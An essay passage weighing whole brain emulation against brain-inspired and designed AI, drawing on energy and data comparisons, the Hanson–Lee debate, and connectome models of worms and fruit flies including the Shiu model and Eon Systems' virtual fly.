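The brain's advantage is much clearer in learning. Training a leading language model in 2025 took about 10²⁵ operations. If the chips managed a trillion operations per joule, that is 10¹³ joules, or as much energy as 800 brains use in their first 20 years. That may be a reasonable amount, because a company can copy the result for millions of users, whereas every child has to start again. But teaching the model anything more also takes a lot of energy. Fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, takes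 roughly 0.1 to 1 percent of the original operations, or as much energy as one to eight brains use in those 20 years. The model also loses some of what it had learned, while a person can learn a new fact in seconds and keep it.

The difference in data is larger still. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which at two tokens a word is about 34,000 times as much text. The comparison overstates people's efficiency a little, because they also learn from sight and touch and start with whatever evolution built in. Even so, data-efficiency is the brain's strongest advantage over AI, as Kokotajlo's imaginary critic recognised. AI became highly capable without matching it, much as airplanes succeeded without matching the albatross's energy efficiency.

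### Feathers on an airplane

Olin-Ammentorp responds to the criticism that borrowing from the brain is like "gluing feathers to the wings of an airplane". He grants that only airplanes can carry hundreds of people across the Pacific. But until drones arrived, no aircraft could take one small item from one place to another as carrier pigeons had done for centuries. He compares today's AI to the large airliner. AI works best in a data centre, where thousands of users share its costs, and it depends on people to describe the world in text.

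His example is a driver who notices an unusual rumble from the front right wheel after a turn. A language model may well be able to say what is wrong and what the repair will cost. But the driver first has to pick out that sound from the traffic, the weather and the car's normal noises, and realise it is worth asking about. A machine that did this for itself would have to handle large amounts of sensory data in one place, act in real time, and learn from what happened without expensive retraining.

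For machines like that, he recommends several ideas from biology. One is to store recent experiences separately and merge them into long-term knowledge later, as the brain appears to do when it replays them during sleep. Another is hardware that does its calculations in the same place it stores its data, since moving data uses a lot of energy. But he warns that a chatbot that kept learning from its users might let malicious ones undo its safety training, so its makers may not want it to keep learning. He also says that no current theory can show whether today's networks could be a hundredth of their size.

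This answers the objection about feathers, but it supports only selective borrowing. A designer who wants a cheap robot that learns on the job should study how brains store memories, because brains can learn this way and current AI mostly can't. That gap gives little reason to imitate brains in a data centre, where electricity is available and one training run serves everyone. Growth in compute may also outweigh the benefit of a borrowed idea, since a tenfold saving equals about one year of recent progress.

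The efficiency gap is an even weaker reason to copy a whole brain in silicon. Chirimuuta argues that the brain uses little energy because it exploits the chemistry of living cells. She gives the example of a person signalling with one arm. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm conveys one bit. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, it conveys four bits, but the code then depends on having something that bends like an arm and is harder to transfer to a lamp. Because evolution had to use the properties of its material, she expects the brain's methods to be very hard to reproduce in anything else. She concludes that human-like AI, in which she includes consciousness and understanding, is not feasible on digital hardware.

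She and Kokotajlo start from the same premise, that evolution produces intricate designs because it has limited resources to work with. He infers that engineers with power to spare can ignore much of the intricacy, while she concludes that they cannot reproduce it. Both can be right, since she allows that neural networks may have, or may come to have, an "alien" kind of intelligence. Her argument is far from proven, because nobody knows how much of the chemistry matters to thought. If she is right, though, a digital copy of a brain would need a lot of resources to simulate all that chemistry, and would lose the efficiency that made the brain attractive to copy.

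## Does the argument count against copying a brain without understanding it?

A digital brain that used most of its energy to simulate chemistry could still be worth building if it were the only route to machine intelligence that needed no theory of intelligence. Supporters of whole brain emulation claim roughly this. Nobody in 1903 could scan a bird and build a working replica from the scan, so the failures of early inventors don't obviously count against their claim.

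### Moving an old program to a new machine

The economist Robin Hanson compares brain emulation to moving software from an old computer to a new one. He described two ways to do this in an interview with the science writer John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works, and write a new one that behaves similarly. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which imitates the old computer on the new one, and run the original program unchanged. The processor in the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s games console, had 56 basic instructions, such as adding two numbers. Someone who reproduces those instructions and the console's other chips correctly can run hundreds of games without knowing the rules of any of them.

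Hanson said that to do the same with a brain, engineers will need cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. He thought all three would probably be good enough within about a century. When Horgan objected that scientists can't explain brains, Hanson answered that engineers have to understand only the cells, not why the cells work together as they do.

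Hanson's argument, which isn't about flight, would put brain emulation in a different reference class from the ten cases that Tyler and his critic listed. Engineers matched nature without making a replica in all ten, but people routinely run exact copies of old software on emulators. If emulating a brain is more like running an old game than like building a water filter, we can learn little about it from cases like the water filter.

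Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) makes the same claim in more technical terms. It distinguishes knowing how a piece of brain is built and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. An emulation needs only the first kind of knowledge, which consists of a database of low-level details and a set of rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers could have all of this and still not know how the parts produce intelligence. In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (2013), Sandberg described the goal as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

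*Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes through several assumptions that the plan depends on. Some are philosophical, such as the view that the mind is physical, and others are closer to engineering. Researchers must be able to understand the brain's components well enough to model them, and it must be feasible to build a computer that can run the model. There must also be "scale separation", a level of detail below which the particulars don't matter. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* explains this with the example of a Nintendo emulator, which has to reproduce the console's operations on bits but can ignore the quality of its silicon.

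### Is a brain like a computer running a program?

Tyler thought the software comparison was misleading. He argued that an emulator is worth writing only when most of the complexity is in the program being moved. In a brain, he said, most of the complexity is in the fine structure and the environment, and the large-scale organisation mostly develops from those. If so, the scan supplies only the easy part, and engineers still have to model the rest. He added that a brain has no natural split between program and machine.

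The brain has no split between hardware and software, but this may not matter much. Learning changes the connections in a person's brain, and an emulation can include such changes if its makers know the rules that govern them. Tyler's point about complexity is more serious, but it is partly an empirical question, because it depends on how detailed a model of a cell must be for a network of such cells to behave correctly.

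In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011), the writer Timothy B. Lee went further and saw no reason to think emulation would ever work. Engineers can emulate a computer, he argued, because its designers wrote a specification that says exactly which details matter. A brain has no designer and therefore no specification, so anyone who models it has to judge what to leave out, and will never judge perfectly. Lee expected the small errors to grow, as they do in weather forecasts.

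Errors don't always grow, however. If an error of one part in a million doubles at every step, it is as large as the quantity itself after 20 steps, but if it halves at every step, it soon becomes negligible. One of Lee's readers made this objection, and another pointed out that a weather model can have a realistic climate even though it can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next month. Similarly, a brain simulation may produce a working mind even if it can't predict what a particular person will do next.

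Hanson replied in a blog post, *Signal Mappers Decouple*, that brains differ from weather because evolution shaped them to process signals. A telephone line contains a huge number of moving atoms, but it is useful only if the caller's words don't depend on most of them. Hanson argued that any signal processor has to isolate its signals from the rest of its physics, so a model needs only the signals and the rules that turn inputs into outputs. As evidence, he noted that people still function after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of drugs. He also cited the 200,000 people who had artificial ears at the time, which do a natural ear's job without simulating its physics.

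Lee answered in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (2011) that the ear was a poor example. Nobody made an artificial ear by scanning a natural one. Engineers had known how to turn sound into electrical signals for more than a century, and they built a device that does this very differently from the natural ear. He is right, so the artificial ear belongs with the airplane as a success of design. Hanson replied that emulation needs a decent model of how each type of cell processes signals, but no further understanding of the brain.

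Lee also used proteins to show that knowing the parts does not always let a computer predict the whole. He doubted that even the most powerful computers would predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did so for most proteins within a decade, but it learned from known structures instead of simulating the physics. Lee was too pessimistic about the result, but the method that succeeded was a designed network, which fits the argument from flight.

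Hanson's point about signals is a good reason to expect that some simplified description of a brain exists, but it doesn't show how simple that description would be. Signals in a brain need not stay in separate channels, because natural selection can favor the use of any chemical that drifts from one cell to another if the animal benefits.

### What forty years with the worm's wiring have shown

Researchers have had a complete connectome since 1986, when White and colleagues published one for *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* counts 302 neurons in the hermaphrodite and 385 in the male. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says the map took 15 years to make and shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical junctions. White's team pieced it together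 from several worms.

A wiring diagram and a rough idea of how neurons work have not been enough to emulate this worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl but can't yet reproduce behaviours such as learning or following a scent. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm combines simple sensing with a realistic zigzag crawl.

Measurements of living worms help explain the slow progress. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals did not spread as models based on the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through a synapse, and a map of synapses doesn't show these routes.

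This doesn't refute Hanson, whose recipe requires a model of each type of cell as well as the wiring. Nobody has a full set of those models for the worm. Researchers can measure the electrical behaviour of only one or a few of its neurons at a time, and large recordings of its neural activity cover about half its neurons. But Hanson understated the task when he said that engineers need "only" to understand how each type of cell processes signals, because that has been the hard part even for a worm with just 302 neurons.

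### A fly's brain made of identical neurons

Results from the fruit fly are much more encouraging for supporters of emulation. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned this wiring map into a working model, adding almost nothing to it.

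The team simulated 127,400 neurons, all with the same settings. Each one rests at −52 millivolts. Incoming signals push its voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and if it reaches −45 millivolts the neuron fires and resets. The size of each push depends on the number of synapses between the two neurons, which comes from the connectome. Whether the push is up or down depends on whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits others, which the team took from existing predictions of the chemical each neuron releases.

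The model's only adjustable number was the strength of a single synapse, set at 0.275 millivolts. A synapse's effect fades in a few milliseconds, while the receiving neuron responds more slowly. We calculate from the model's equations that about 160 synapses have to be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

Shiu and colleagues modeled a fly's brain without putting in a theory of feeding. They switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar and watched a motor neuron called MN9, which helps a fly extend its feeding tube. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 out of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths at random.

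Next they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and in living flies bred so that light would switch on the chosen cells. The model predicted that 11 types would make the feeding tube extend, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no such effect, four also made it extend. The predictions were therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But most types have no effect, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been correct for 92 of them, or 87 percent. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do make the tube extend, with one false alarm.

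The team could check 164 predictions, and 91 percent agreed with experiment, or 84 percent without the 106 cell types. Some of these predictions were surprising. One group of taste neurons seemed to attract flies to mild salt, but the model implied that these neurons would discourage feeding, and in living flies they did. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons both connected directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons kept the other group from doing so.

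The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, the differences between their receptors, direct electrical junctions, neurons that don't fire in pulses, internal states such as hunger, and chemicals that act over long distances. It also assumes that every neuron is silent until something activates it, so a neuron that works by quieting others has nothing to quiet. The model failed to predict that activating one such cell type makes a fly extend its feeding tube. Another failed prediction involved a cell type that probably communicates by releasing small proteins, as some of the worm's neurons do.

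These results count against Tyler's view of where the complexity lies, at least for reflexes in a fly. The model neurons were about as simple as they could be, so nearly all the information came from the wiring, and shuffling it ruined the behaviour. The results also support Hanson, because the researchers put in rules for the parts and got some correct behaviour from the whole. But a reflex that lasts a second is an easy case. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault points out that wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and determines much of what a fly's brain does, whereas more depends on learning in the cortex of mammals. We would probably learn less about a mouse from a map that only counts synapses.

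### Emulation in 2025 and 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom do. A simulation has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. By this standard the fly model is an early step towards an emulation.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map showing synapses | What models can do |
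|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system | Crawl, with simple sensing |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Predict feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons | Imitate pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, with 16,000 cells | Run at nearly full size with simplified parts, as tests of hardware |

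Mapping has become much cheaper, largely because AI now does most of the tracing of neurons through microscope images. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The full set of images would take up at least two billion terabytes.

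Recording what neurons do is harder to scale up because it requires a living brain. No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording in larger brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future. They also say that nobody can yet reliably use a circuit's structure to work out what the circuit does. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

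In March 2026, the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself, and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company had connected Shiu's model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the body's contact with sugar or dust activates sensory neurons in the model. The program then reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and sends instructions such as "turn" or "groom" to controllers that can already move the legs.

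*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a post on LessWrong, objects that these controllers produce most of the visible behaviour. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward would produce much the same video. In its own account, Eon calls the visual activity in the display "somewhat decorative" and says the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

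Two weeks later, a group at the University of Washington showed that a lifelike walk proves little. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues attached the roundworm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked, although worms have no legs. With enough training, almost any network of neurons might produce a walk this way. Shiu, who now works at Eon, agreed that the company's fly was not a full copy. His 2024 model is better evidence than the video, because he and his colleagues did not train it and they confirmed that it failed when they shuffled its wiring.

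In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that the map covers over 166,000 neurons and that programmers soon had it playing the video game Doom. Mineault examined several such demonstrations and found that in most of them, the connectome did not carry signals all the way from sensation to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber, said that it had overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. The new map makes a better test possible because a model can now include the nerve cord that drives the legs. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, from October 2026, uses such a model without the training that made the sphinx's walk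 so uninformative.

### Would half a mechanical bird have been enough?

Another argument against emulation is that, although it is possible, brain-inspired AI will always come first. Suppose someone in 1850 had set out to build a mechanical bird, complete in every feather. Long before finishing, the builder would have had a wing that produced lift and could have attached it to an airplane. By the same reasoning, anyone who gets halfway to an emulation will know enough to build brain-inspired AI, which is easier because it can leave out whatever isn't needed. Lee came close to this view when he told a reader that strong AI, if it ever came, would come from understanding the brain at a high level and starting afresh in conventional software. The reader agreed, and added that hardware built on the brain's principles would come before hardware that could accept a copy of an actual brain.

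How long a lead this gives brain-inspired AI over emulation depends on which mechanisms researchers work out first. Suppose a brain relies on 20 mechanisms and researchers work out one a year in random order. Emulation needs all 20, so it arrives in year 20. If any 5 mechanisms are enough for a useful machine, brain-inspired AI arrives in year 5. If the machine needs a particular 5, researchers work out the last of them in year 17.5 on average (5 × 21 / 6), which cuts the lead from 15 years to 2.5. In practice, researchers will look first for whatever seems most useful rather than work in random order.

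Hanson could answer that emulation doesn't proceed by working out mechanisms at all. A partial scan doesn't produce a partial mind, so a team that copies without understanding might learn little it could use before the copy runs. But people who work on emulation don't expect to proceed this way. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with small animals, partly to find out which biological details are essential, which a designer would also want to know. The fly model has already produced some of this knowledge. By silencing simulated neurons one at a time, Shiu and colleagues narrowed the feeding circuit to 14 neurons that, in the model, both respond to sugar and are sufficient and necessary to drive MN9.

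Engineers have also begun to use unfinished copies of brains. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into the controller of a simulated fly's body. This is a modest use, and the leading AI systems draw nothing from connectomes. Convolutional networks are a better example of partial knowledge being useful, since Fukushima needed only a rough outline of a cat's visual cortex to design their ancestor. The argument was right that brain-inspired AI would come before emulation, since such AI is in daily use and nobody has emulated a worm. But the useful knowledge came from ordinary neuroscience, decades before emulation was a serious project.

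The history of flight has a similar pattern. Lilienthal's glider is the best candidate for a half-built bird. It had a bird's curved wings without the flapping, and the Wrights started from his results. But he built it because he had studied lift, not because he was partway through a replica. Mechanical birds contributed much less. Toy birds driven by twisted rubber flew in France in the early 1870s, about the same time as Alphonse Pénaud's fixed-wing model and some seventy years after Cayley had worked out that a wing need not flap. So inventors reached the airplane through a partial understanding of birds, but they did not get that understanding from a half-finished copy. The history therefore supports the expected order, with brain-inspired machines before emulations, better than it supports the idea that failed emulations will teach people how to build brain-inspired machines.

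### When only the original will do

Tyler expected that few people would care about emulating brains once other intelligent machines existed, just as few now want airplanes with flapping wings. That is plausible if all anyone wants is intelligence. Engineers usually do better with a fresh design, but that doesn't help people who are interested in emulation because they hope to preserve a particular person. To a lesser degree, researchers who want to test treatments for brain disease on a model also need a copy, because the model has to go wrong in the ways a brain does.

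A copy meant to preserve someone has to meet a different standard from the one Hanson had in mind in his argument with Lee. Hanson wanted machines that could take over most jobs, and thought the equivalent of human brains on mild drugs would be good enough. A substitute worker could still do accounts after losing every memory of childhood, but that loss would defeat the purpose of a copy meant to preserve a person.

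Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would remember the event or report that it didn't. A better language model would not solve the problem, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

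The details that make someone a particular person also have to come from that person's brain. White and colleagues could combine several worms into one map because worms are so alike. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* predicts that even an uploaded fly would depend on measurements from thousands of other flies to fill in what images of its own brain can't show. Other people's brains could supply general facts for a human upload, such as how a type of cell responds to a signal, but not what the person has learned, which is probably stored largely in the strengths of individual synapses. Current methods of mapping a brain at this level destroy it, so those strengths would have to be readable from preserved tissue.

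The task is easier in one respect than Lee's argument suggests. Another of his readers asked whether he would become a different person if he woke up five minutes late one morning, since this might eventually change his whole life. If he wouldn't, a copy has to start with the same memories and character and go on learning and changing as a person does, but it doesn't have to do exactly what the original would have done.

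Whether such a copy would *be* the person is a separate question. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that someone would have to convince the emulation that it was one, because it would remember being the human a moment before the scan. Those memories wouldn't settle whether the original survived. The same scan could start two copies with equally vivid memories, and they could both be the person who was scanned only if they were also the same individual as each other. People who think survival requires the original brain have no reason to want the procedure, however accurate it becomes, but those who think memory and character are enough may still want it long after designed AI has surpassed human beings at everything else.
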